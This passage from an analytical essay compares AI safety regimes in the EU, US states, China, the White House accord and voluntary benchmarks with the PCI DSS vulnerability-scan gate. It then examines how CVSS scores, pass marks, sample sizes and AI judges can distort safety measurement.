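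The AI Office gets far more detail than a merchant's bank does. The developer's report must contain all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks, explain how each test was run and scored, and include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must also justify its decision to proceed, describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and, if no independent evaluator took part, explain why the Code allowed this. The prediction that technical detail disappears from decisions should therefore hold less well in Europe, as long as the office has enough staff to read the reports. The experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

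Following the Code is optional, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act, but the Act's duties are legally binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement set to start a year later. The Commission can demand information or access to a model, and it can order a recall. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

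### California and New York: keeping a published promise

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

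The framework must explain how the developer sets and checks thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the law does not specify them. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The developer may run all the tests itself, and a poor result doesn't by itself break the law.

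Under California's SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law can therefore make a voluntary pass mark enforceable, such as a promise not to release a model above a certain score. Some developers have set pass marks, including xAI, whose framework contains numerical thresholds. A developer can avoid a violation by changing its promise before it releases the model, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

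As a side effect, this may lead cautious developers to remove numbers from their frameworks. It is easier to show that a company broke its promise when the promise sets a precise threshold than when it uses a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards", whose meaning the company's lawyers can dispute. Comparing successive frameworks could show whether developers are removing numbers.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a gate based on judgement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties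 can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A single framework can meet much of what European and American rules require. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework that draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. METR warns that the sample may not comply fully with either, and that it does not represent what METR would recommend without those rules.

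### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the commitments as "morally binding" and notes that they could lead to federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed and summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

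The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published deadlines after a meeting with the companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

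The deadlines are for setting up a process, and none requires a model to achieve a particular result. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House said the controls should monitor the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend, and ensure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An auditor could check whether a company has such controls, but would need a more specific standard to decide whether they are good enough.

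The phrase "minimum internal standards" allows six different minimums. The card industry has a common manual for its scanning companies and a test they must pass. The accord's published deadlines include neither for auditors, so an auditor's approval at one developer might mean something quite different from approval at another.

There may be more specific rules that the public cannot see. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies attended an August meeting at the White House about regulating frontier models. The government did not publish the resulting rules, and smaller developers were unhappy about it. If those rules contain any pass marks, developers who weren't at the meeting can't prepare for them, and researchers can't check whether they are sensible.

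### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation that would go further than the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. This gate would rest on judgement, and the government would make the final decision. Amodei also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

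A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was weaker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Few models would be blocked under that standard. Unlike the bill, the card industry requires its scanning companies to be approved.

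In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that will do testing inside the company, each within an agreed scope. They can publish their findings, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays. The agreements give outsiders a better view of OpenAI's models but do not commit the company to a common pass mark.

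### Voluntary grades and certificates

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and unreliable medical advice. MLCommons sends a system about 12,000 secret prompts, and a group of AI models judges whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules. Developers can practise on a separate public set.

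The system then gets one of five grades. It gets "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its responses break the rules. The other grades depend on how it compares with a reference system made up of two fairly small, openly available models. A system gets "Good" if it produces between half and one and a half times as many bad responses as the reference. It gets "Very Good" if it produces fewer than that, "Fair" if it produces more, up to three times as many as the reference, and "Poor" beyond that. A "Good" system is therefore about as safe as the reference models, which may or may not be safe enough for a particular use.

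AILuminate has no pass mark, and a "Poor" grade does not stop anyone from selling a system. A buyer could easily set a minimum grade in its contracts, much as banks write PCI DSS into theirs. This would not take a new law, and AILuminate could probably become a close copy of the card industry's gate with less effort than any other scheme here.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, takes the opposite approach. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how the organisation assesses risks, and what it does when something goes wrong. An outside certification body reviews documents and interviews staff. If it finds a serious gap, the organisation must fix it before receiving a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

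Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification. The certification covers the company's management system and doesn't show that any version of its model, Claude, reached a certain level of safety. A company could be certified even if its model did badly on a safety benchmark, as long as it recorded the result and followed its own procedures for handling it.

### How close each regime comes to the card industry's gate

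China's regime is the closest match, because companies must complete an assessment with the same numerical pass marks for everyone. It is still looser than the PCI DSS external scan. A Chinese company can write the questions, mark the answers and explain away a shortfall, while a merchant faces an outside tester and has to resolve every flaw that fails the scan. If fixed pass marks distort AI developers' work, China is the most likely place for that to be happening already. This would be hard for researchers to check, because companies submit their assessment reports to the regulator and TC260 does not require them to publish the results.

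The EU Code resembles the card industry's gate only in that an unacceptable result should stop a release. It is closer to the PCI DSS rule for internal scans, which lets an organisation rank its own risks. ISO/IEC 42001 has independent assessors but no score for the product. The two state laws and the White House accord do not resemble the gate, except where a developer has written a pass mark into its own framework and California or New York can hold the developer to it.

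| Type | Regime | Pass mark | Who tests | If the result falls short | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical gate | PCI DSS external scan, for comparison | No flaw at 4.0 or above, with exceptions | Approved outside company | Repair or successful dispute, then a new result | Contract |
| Numerical gate | China's TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | 90% acceptable outputs; separate marks for refusals and training data | The company or a firm it hires; officials also test | Explanation or plan; the regulator decides on the filing | Compulsory assessment and filing; recommended standard |
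| Judgement | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Set by each developer | The developer, often with outside evaluators | Hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards, reassess | Binding Act; optional Code |
| Judgement | Amodei's proposed legislation | None | The developer and outside evaluators | Government could block risky training | Proposal only |
| Judgement | ISO/IEC 42001 | None for the model | Outside certification body | No certificate until the company corrects serious gaps | Voluntary |
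| Test or disclose | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None, unless the developer's framework has one | The developer | Penalty only for breaking the law or the developer's own framework | Binding; New York's from January 2027 |
| Test or disclose | White House accord | None | Internal team and external auditor | No stated penalty | Voluntary |
| Test or disclose | OpenAI's agreements with assessors | None in common | Four outside organisations | Assessors can publish, subject to redactions | Contract |
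| Test or disclose | MLCommons AILuminate | None; five grades | MLCommons | A lower grade | Voluntary |

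## What a single number leaves out, and how steady it is

China's 90% threshold and the card industry's 4.0 threshold both depend on someone first reducing a lot of information to one number. FIRST publishes the CVSS formula, so anyone can work through it and see what a score leaves out and how much it can depend on one analyst's judgement. AI benchmarks lose information in some of the same ways and have a few other problems.

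### The formula behind a base score

Approved Scanning Vendors mostly use base scores from CVSS 3.1. To produce one, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. FIRST gives nearly every answer a fixed weight:

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical contact 0.2 |
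| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage can cross a security boundary | Unchanged or changed; selects the formula |
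| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How badly each one suffers | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

If the scope is unchanged, the calculation has four steps:

1. Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
2. Impact = 6.42 × impact sub-score
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
4. Base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

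A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope changes, the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5. In that case, step 2 also becomes 7.52 × (sub-score − 0.029) − 3.25 × (sub-score − 0.02)^15, and the formula multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 before capping it.

An attacker can try to exploit either of the two information leaks on the invented shop's web server over the internet, without an account or help from a user. Both leaks give away a little data and do no other damage, so both have an impact of 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41. The easy leak has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. For the hard one, 0.44 replaces 0.77 and the result is 2.22. Adding impact to exploitability and rounding up gives scores of 5.3 and 3.7.

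The easy leak's vector begins AV:N/AC:L/PR:N. The hard leak's vector is identical except that it has AC:H, and that one letter decides whether the shop passes its scan. FIRST tells analysts to rate attack complexity "low" if an attacker can expect repeatable success, and "high" if the attacker must first put some measurable effort into preparing or carrying out the attack. There is no rating in between, so an unsure analyst still has to choose one of the two.

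Other answers matter less for this flaw. If the attacker needed an ordinary user's account or somebody to click a link, the easy leak's score would drop to 4.3, which still fails. If the attacker needed an administrator's account, the score would drop to 2.7.

### Many flaws, one score

The eight answers can combine in 2,592 ways (4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3), but CVSS has far fewer possible scores. Its scale runs from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1, and the mildest flaw that does any damage scores 1.6, which leaves at most 86 scores, including 0.0.

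Combinations that share a score can describe very different problems. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the most common vectors among 73,446 CVEs that the National Vulnerability Database had scored by January 2021. Three of these vectors score 7.5 and describe flaws that are easy to exploit over a network, need no account and do serious damage of only one kind. The kind of damage differs by vector: 3,228 flaws exposed data, 1,626 let an attacker alter it and 3,834 took the system offline.

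Stolen data could ruin a shop that takes cards, while an outage costs it some sales. The card industry's exemption for flaws that only cause outages reflects this. Someone running safety-critical machinery might well rank the same flaws in the opposite order. Art Manion, a vulnerability analyst at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this point in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, and complains that the equation fixes the balance for everyone. That is true of the base score, which the card industry's gate starts from, although optional environmental metrics let an organisation give confidentiality, integrity or availability more or less weight.

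The vector also makes arguments more useful. Manion thinks it is odd to argue over a score of 8.8 when the whole system is flawed, but he sees some value in arguing about whether an attacker can reach a flaw over a network. The two sides can settle that question by looking at the software.

### Where the weights came from

CVSS's weights come from its maintainers' judgments of severity, not from records of attacks. Between 2014 and 2015, the maintainers described a set of real flaws in CVSS terms and sorted them into five levels of severity: low, medium-low, medium-high, high and critical. They then hired mathematicians (from Deloitte & Touche, according to FIRST) to find a formula that gave each flaw a score in the range for its level.

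There were five levels but only four ranges, so the contractors could put medium-low flaws in either the low or the medium range, whichever fitted better, as Mell and colleagues explain. The boundary between those ranges is 4.0. For some kinds of flaw, whether a merchant passes a scan today may therefore depend on a choice that made the formula easier to fit.

No formula fitted every case. FIRST accepts scores that miss their intended range by up to about half a point. In its example, a flaw meant to be high can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. With the same margin, a flaw the experts considered low could score 4.3 and fail a scan, and one they considered medium could score 3.6 and pass.

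### Arithmetic on ranked categories

Manion co-wrote *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) with his colleague Jonathan Spring, who led the paper, and three others. Its main technical objection is that the formula does arithmetic on ranked categories as if they were quantities. "Low" and "high" complexity are like first and second place in a race. Their order means something, but it doesn't show how far apart they are, so adding or multiplying them makes no sense. CVSS gives its categories numbers and then does both. Mell and colleagues quote a later version of the critique, which compares this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6".

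The 2018 paper objected that the specification gave neither evidence nor theory for turning the categories into numbers at all, such as 0.77 for low complexity, or for combining them in this way. Outsiders also couldn't check how the maintainers had ranked the original flaws, and a different ranking would have produced a different formula. Manion, who belonged to the group that maintains CVSS, told TechTarget that even internally "we didn't even write it down that well".

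The shop's hard leak shows why this could matter. Suppose that high complexity weighed 0.50 instead of 0.44. The order of the categories would be the same, since 0.50 is still well below 0.77, and nothing about the leak would have changed. But its score would rise from 3.7 to 4.0, and the shop would fail. (In practice, the contractors would probably have adjusted other weights to compensate.)

One reply from defenders of CVSS is that critics blame the system for other people's misuse of it. Bruce Monroe of Intel, who worked on CVSS, made this case in a mailing-list discussion of the paper, which Groves (2019) joined in *Re: CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*. He conceded that some of the answers are subjective, but argued that an organisation that treats the score as a measure of risk needs better education, not a better formula.

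Manion largely agrees that the documentation is clear, but he says almost everyone takes the free base score and stops there. A base score starts from the worst case and should fall as users add context. The card industry's external scan has made using the base score alone the normal procedure.

The other reply is that the scores are fine as a ranking. Groves endorsed a message from Wim Remes, who called the numbers good for ranking flaws "but horrible to perform math on". Mell and colleagues agree, and they include Spring, who led the 2018 critique. They accept that this kind of arithmetic is usually invalid, but argue that a formula can be used as a black box as long as somebody tests whether it ranks flaws correctly.

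They ran such a test with twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS, who ranked 66 vectors that together described 90% of the database's flaws. Using a program that showed two vectors at a time, each expert chose the more severe one and said whether the gap was large, or called them equal. The experts were told to ignore existing scores. The researchers merged the twelve rankings by a voting procedure, then calculated how far the real scores would have to move to agree with the result. The difference was 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Only one vector was in the wrong severity range, scoring 6.8 when it belonged in the high range, and none was on the wrong side of 4.0.

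This is good evidence that the formula reproduces its makers' opinions about common kinds of flaw. The researchers didn't test the other 2,430 combinations that do damage, or check whether the experts' opinions match the harm that flaws actually cause. The merged ranking also hides a fair amount of disagreement. On average, two experts disagreed on 22.5% of pairs, and on 14.4% of pairs they disagreed about which flaw was worse. One expert repeated the whole exercise and contradicted their own first answers on 27.9% of pairs.

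The ranking defence suits a pass mark, because a gate only needs scores that put the worse flaws above a line and the milder ones below it. Averaging CVSS scores would be meaningless, but the card industry's gate doesn't average them. The defence doesn't explain why the line is at 4.0, and it depends on the order being right near that line.

### What CVSS 4.0 changed

According to Radical Notion's *How is a CVSS score calculated?*, CVSS 4.0 replaces the old formula with a "MacroVector" lookup, which sorts combinations of answers into groups and starts from a score assigned to the group. This partly addresses the objection about arithmetic, because the maintainers can rank the groups directly.

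The questions analysts answer have also changed. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, they now choose between no user interaction, passive interaction and active interaction, and they rate damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. The separate ratings replace scope, which many analysts found confusing. The vector therefore holds more detail. Its six impact ratings, with three answers each, can combine in 729 ways, compared with 54 in version 3.1, counting scope. The score still runs from 0 to 10, so more combinations share each value.

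Version 4.0 also does little for people who use only the freely available score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that, until somebody supplies information about threats and the local environment, the score assumes the highest severity for both. New supplemental metrics can record other facts about a flaw but never change the score. None of this affects merchants' quarterly scans yet, because they still use older versions.

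### When scorers disagree

The CVSS formula always gives the same score for the same inputs, so any inconsistency comes from the people who choose the inputs. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) measured this inconsistency with an online survey of 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for 6.5 years on average. The researchers split them at random into two groups and gave each person four flaws to score. They chose common types of flaw that experienced analysts said caused arguments, and focused on three metrics: attack vector, user interaction and scope.

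One item was a flaw in Google's Chrome browser that attackers can exploit when a victim downloads malicious content. About 70% of participants called this a network attack, which agrees with FIRST's published examples, and 30% called it local. For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose local, the official answer, and 40% chose network. The researchers describe the agreement as poor in both cases. Scoring accuracy had more to do with the metrics themselves than with participants' experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% had never read.

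Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. This figure is the share of people, not the share of ratings, that changed. Each person scored four flaws, so if one changed rating was enough to count, and each rating had an independent one-in-four chance of changing, about 68% of people would have changed at least one. That is still a lot of change for professionals looking at identical descriptions. But the researchers chose contentious flaws, and participants reported that about ten people on average take part in an evaluation at work, which may even out some individual lapses.

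Much of this disagreement wouldn't affect a card-security scan. A flaw that gives an attacker full control once a user opens a file scores 8.8 as a network attack and 7.8 as a local one, and both scores fail. The disagreement matters when a disputed answer moves a flaw's score across 4.0. Survey participants were inconsistent in rating a web server that announces its software and version number to every visitor, much like the shop's easy leak. The flaw scores 0.0 if the analyst thinks the announcement does no damage in itself, and 5.3 if the analyst counts it as a small loss of confidentiality.

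Because ASVs share a database, two shops with the same flaw usually get the same result. But the shared score may have come from one analyst's judgment on one day, and a different judgment would have changed the result for every shop with that flaw.

Wunder and colleagues found that 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% considered it useful. These views are easier to reconcile if people mostly use the score to start a discussion than if the score decides the outcome.

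### Outsiders scoring curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free tool and software library for transferring data over the internet. In *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), he says curl has more than 20 billion installations on a huge variety of systems. His team draws on its knowledge of the code and how people use it to label each flaw low, medium, high or critical, and doesn't publish CVSS scores.

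Other organisations supply the missing scores. In late 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scored a curl flaw, CVE-2024-11053, at 9.1, which is critical. Stenberg's team had rated it low because an attack would work only in unusual circumstances. He asked CISA to lower the score to at most 5.3, the figure he had managed to get from a CVSS calculator. Within 90 minutes, CISA changed it to 3.4 without explaining why.

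At a pass mark of 4.0, the same flaw would cause a failed scan under the first score and Stenberg's proposed score, but not under the final one. Stenberg concludes that the scoring is arbitrary, and argues that analysts who handle thousands of flaws in unfamiliar products can't get them all right. He also doubts that any single score could suit every use of a library as widespread as curl.

Readers of Stenberg's post raised fair objections. One said that CISA's mistake isn't a fault in CVSS, and another asked how the curl team could be confident about risks to users it knows nothing about. Software makers may also have an interest in calling their own flaws minor, although one reader had seen no sign of this from curl. The project could stop CISA by publishing its own scores, but Stenberg refuses because he would have to supply a full vector, and filling in answers just to reach a chosen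 score would be close to lying. His case best supports letting people who know the software check a score before others act on it.

### Averaging across harms

China's pass marks have already shown that an average can hide a serious failure. It can also make two very different models look alike. Suppose a tester sends two models 1,000 harmful requests, 100 in each of ten categories, one of which is biological weapons:

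| Requests answered | Biological weapons | Nine other categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Model B | 50 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 50 of 1,000 |

Both models refuse 95% of the requests, just enough to meet China's minimum refusal rate, so a regulator who sees only that figure can't tell them apart. But model B helps with half of the requests about biological weapons. It is probably easier to repair than model A, since all of its failures are on that topic, and much more dangerous until it is repaired.

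Giving severe categories more weight would separate the two models. If an answer about biological weapons counted 100 times as much as any other, model A would score 545 points of harm and model B 5,000. But the 100 is hard to justify. Nearly everyone would agree that help with a biological weapon is worse than an insult, but that is only a ranking. Turning it into a multiple repeats the step that Spring and his colleagues objected to in CVSS.

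A tester can avoid the weights by reporting each category separately, but the results are less precise because each rate then rests on fewer requests. If the requests are treated as a random sample, a standard calculation puts the true failure rate between about 3.7% and 6.5% for 50 failures in 1,000, and between about 1.6% and 11.3% for Model A's five failures in 100.

### How many clean trials are enough

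A test with no failures can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives a harmful answer less than 5% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of no failures in n independent trials would be 0.95^n, which is 5.1% for 58 trials and 4.8% for 59. The developer therefore needs 59 trials without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence.

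The 95% confidence level describes the test method. A model with a true failure rate of 5% or more would produce such a clean run less than one time in 20. This doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of a failure rate below 5%, because that chance also depends on what was already known about the model.

Stricter claims need far more trials:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures |
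|---|---|
| Failure rate under 5% | 59 |
| Failure rate under 1% | 299 |
| Failure rate under 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single failure raises the first figure from 59 to 93. For a model with millions of users, even a rate of 0.1% could mean thousands of harmful answers.

The smallest categories in some tests have too few questions to establish much about a model. Under China's 2025 standard, a refusal test could include only about 12 questions on terrorism. A model that refused all 12 could still have a true failure rate as high as 22% on such questions.

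Chance also matters close to a pass mark. Suppose a test uses China's 90% mark for acceptable outputs and draws 1,000 questions from a very large pool. A model that would give acceptable outputs to 89% of the pool should fail, but it has about a one-in-six chance of passing. If it takes the test four times, with a new draw each time, its chance of passing at least once is slightly better than even. Chance helps a merchant much less on a rescan, because an unrepaired flaw normally keeps its score.

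### Rewording and repetition

These calculations assume that each trial is independent and that the questions represent the ones that matter. Test writers often produce a large question bank by rewording a smaller set of ideas. Suppose 1,000 questions consist of 100 ideas, each in ten versions, and a model always treats the ten versions alike. The test then contains only 100 independent pieces of evidence. For a failure rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 4.3 percentage points, rather than the 1.4 calculated from 1,000 independent questions.

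If the model responds differently to different versions of the same request, the score depends on which versions the tester happened to write. The model might refuse a blunt request for instructions but answer the same request when it is set in a story or translated into another language. A failure rate measured only on blunt requests may not hold for those other versions.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. This is another way that two different models can have the same average. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of answering any harmful request each time somebody asks, while another always answers a particular 5% of requests and never answers the rest. Both will score about 5% if the tester asks every question once. But a user who tries the same request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting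 at least one answer from the first model, if the attempts are independent, while repeating a request that the second model refuses will never get an answer. Testers can tell these models apart by asking each question many times and reporting how often the model answers it, which takes more queries but no new questions.

### Grading by another model

People can't read every response in a large test, so testers often use other AI models as judges, as MLCommons does for AILuminate. The judge's mistakes affect the score. Suppose the limit for harmful answers is 5% and the tested model's true rate is 7%. If the judge misses three harmful answers in ten and never flags a safe one, the measured rate is 4.9% and the model passes.

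False alarms matter most when the standard is very strict. AILuminate's top grade allows fewer than 12 bad responses in about 12,000. If the judges wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, a flawless system would be wrongly flagged about 12 times and miss the top grade slightly more than half the time.

Asking more questions reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a judge that consistently scores too high or too low. A weak judge would probably be least reliable in the most dangerous categories, because almost any judge can recognise an insult, while recognising workable instructions for a nerve agent requires knowledge of chemistry. In those categories, it would be in much the same position as a CISA analyst scoring a vulnerability in curl.

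Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring rules rather than the judge. A model may decline a request but then explain the general principle behind it. Suppose a model fully answers 3% of harmful requests and gives this sort of partial help with another 3%. Its refusal rate is 97% if partial help counts as a refusal and 94% if it doesn't, so the rule determines whether the model meets China's 95% mark. Choosing how to count partial help is like choosing between low and high attack complexity in CVSS, except that it affects every borderline response at once.

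Testers usually check the judge by having people grade a random sample and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. That helps only if the people grade consistently, and the survey by Wunder and colleagues is a reason not to assume they do. A tester could have several people grade the same responses, and grade them again some months later, before treating their verdicts as correct.

### Whether the test measures what it names

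A test is valid if it measures what people take it to measure, and a precise test can still be invalid. A refusal benchmark, for example, counts refusals, but people read the result as a measure of safety. One model may refuse a request because it recognizes the danger, while another may refuse because the request contains the word "bomb". The two could get the same score on blunt requests, but the second would help anyone who avoided the word and refuse a historian who used it. China's paired refusal tests should detect some of these errors.

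Tests of dangerous abilities have a different weakness, which is that a score may not reflect what a model can help someone do. A model may do well on a multiple-choice quiz about viruses and still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work. It may also do badly only because it had poor instructions or lacked the right tools, in which case the test understates what a determined user could get from it. In a test of honesty, a false answer may be a lie or a mistake, and the designers have to separate the two. MASK, the benchmark behind xAI's honesty threshold, is designed to do this.

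The exercise by Mell and colleagues offers one way to check validity. Experts could compare pairs of models by reading samples of their behaviour without seeing any scores. Researchers could then check whether the benchmark ranks the models the same way. As with CVSS, agreement would show that the number reflects expert opinion, but the experts might share a mistake. A stronger check would compare scores with what models do after release, but monitoring of released models is still underdeveloped.

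## What gets fixed first when a pass mark applies

The faults in a score matter more once people have to act on it. Under the card industry's rule, any vulnerability scored 4.0 or higher fails the scan. A vulnerability scored 4.1 therefore fails just as one scored 9.8 does, while one scored 3.9 can wait, whether or not attackers are exploiting any of them.

This matters because most firms can't repair everything. Sophos cites research in which the median organisation could fix 15% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. If a firm had 100 open flaws with the same spread of scores as the whole CVE catalogue, about 96 would score 4.0 or above. At 15 repairs a month, the firm would need more than six months to clear those, even if no new ones appeared. A shop with a single web server will have a much shorter list, so the pass mark will probably distort priorities most in firms with many systems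 and few technicians.

### Five flaws and three repairs

Suppose a merchant can make one repair a month and has three months until its next scan. It has five flaws and, unlike any real merchant, knows the chance that attackers will exploit each one in any month it stays open:

| Flaw | CVSS score | Chance of an attack each month |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 | 2% |
| B | 5.3 | 1% |
| C | 4.3 | 20% |
| D | 3.7 | 10% |
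| E | 3.1 | 1% |

To pass, the merchant has to repair A, B and C. It can do so in any order, but the PCI Security Standards Council's 2010 guide recommended starting with the highest score. A merchant that thought only about attackers would start with C and D. If each repair takes effect at the end of its month, the results are:

| Order of repair | Expected attacks before the scan | Expected attacks per month afterwards | Scan |
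|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first: A, B, C | 0.97 | 0.11 | Pass |
| Likeliest attack first: C, D, A | 0.52 | 0.02 | Fail |
| Likeliest first, but only flaws that fail the scan: C, A, B | 0.60 | 0.11 | Pass |

Most of the avoidable risk before the scan comes from making repairs in order of score, highest first, which leaves C open for the full three months. A merchant that repairs C first and still passes is almost as safe during that time as one that ignores the scan. The pass mark adds more risk after the scan, because the merchant has no compliance reason ever to repair D. The merchant that chooses repairs by what attackers exploit ends up safest but fails the scan because it has left B open.

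Real flaws can have scores as misleading as those of C and D. Renney, Chenchiah and colleagues (2025), in *An Open and Adaptable Approach to Vulnerability Risk Scoring*, describe CVE-2022-21894, which attackers used in the BlackLotus malware campaign. The National Vulnerability Database scored it 4.4 and had not changed the score two years after Microsoft confirmed the attacks. Adding the optional CVSS information about attacks and fixes would have lowered the score to 4.2, because an official patch existed. A pass mark of 4.0 would still require a fix, but a firm that fixed the highest scores first would reach this flaw near the end. Sophos gives the example of POODLE, a flaw that affected almost a million websites when it became public but scores only 3.4 under CVSS 3. A rule based on that score alone would make fixing it optional.

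### How well scores track attacks

Raising the pass mark wouldn't solve the problem. Risk Based Prioritization puts about 15% of CVEs in the critical range (9.0 or above), about three times the share that attackers have exploited. A firm that repaired only critical flaws would still spend most of its time on flaws without known attacks. The likelihood of an attack also doesn't rise steadily with the score. Sophos reports an analysis of more than 28,000 vulnerabilities in which those scored 7 were the most likely to have working attack code, and those scored 10 were less likely to have it than those scored 8 or 9.

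In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) tested CVSS with a case-control study, the method researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. Their cases were 1,277 vulnerabilities that the security company Symantec had recorded attackers using. They drew other vulnerabilities from the National Vulnerability Database, matched to the cases by the kind of damage they could do, and checked how many appeared in Symantec's records. They repeated the draw 400 times to measure the effect of chance.

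The researchers treated a CVSS score of 6.0 or above as a warning. In a typical sample, 92% of exploited flaws had a warning, but so did 76% of unexploited ones. Attackers had exploited 5% of the flaws with a warning and 1.4% of those without one. A much better sign of exploitation was whether criminals were selling code to attack the flaw. About three quarters of the flaws targeted by the attack kits the researchers found on the black market were also in Symantec's records.

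The journal version, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), is better known, and Sophos quotes its conclusion that repairing a flaw because of a high score is equivalent to choosing at random. The 2013 figures are less clear-cut. In the main comparison, a flaw with a high score was more than three times as likely to have been attacked. But when the researchers matched flaws in other ways, the gap ranged from 8.5 percentage points in favour of the score to about 20 points against it, and it was mostly negative when they compared flaws in the same software. CVSS probably contains some information about attacks, but not enough to rely on.

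### A test of the 4.0 rule

Allodi and Massacci later tested the card industry's threshold directly in *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2017), applying several repair rules to a sample of 14,380 vulnerabilities. The rule "Fix everything at 4.0 or above" selected 13,715 of them, or 95.4%. The share that attackers had exploited was 23.2 percentage points higher among these than among the rest.

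An alternative rule used two answers from the CVSS vector and ignored the final score. In effect, it selected flaws that were easy or moderately hard to exploit and would do moderate or serious damage. It selected only 57.8% of the vulnerabilities, yet the gap in exploitation was slightly larger, at 26.8 points. The vector therefore contained useful information about attackers' choices that was obscured in the score. This is direct evidence that discarding technical detail can make priorities worse.

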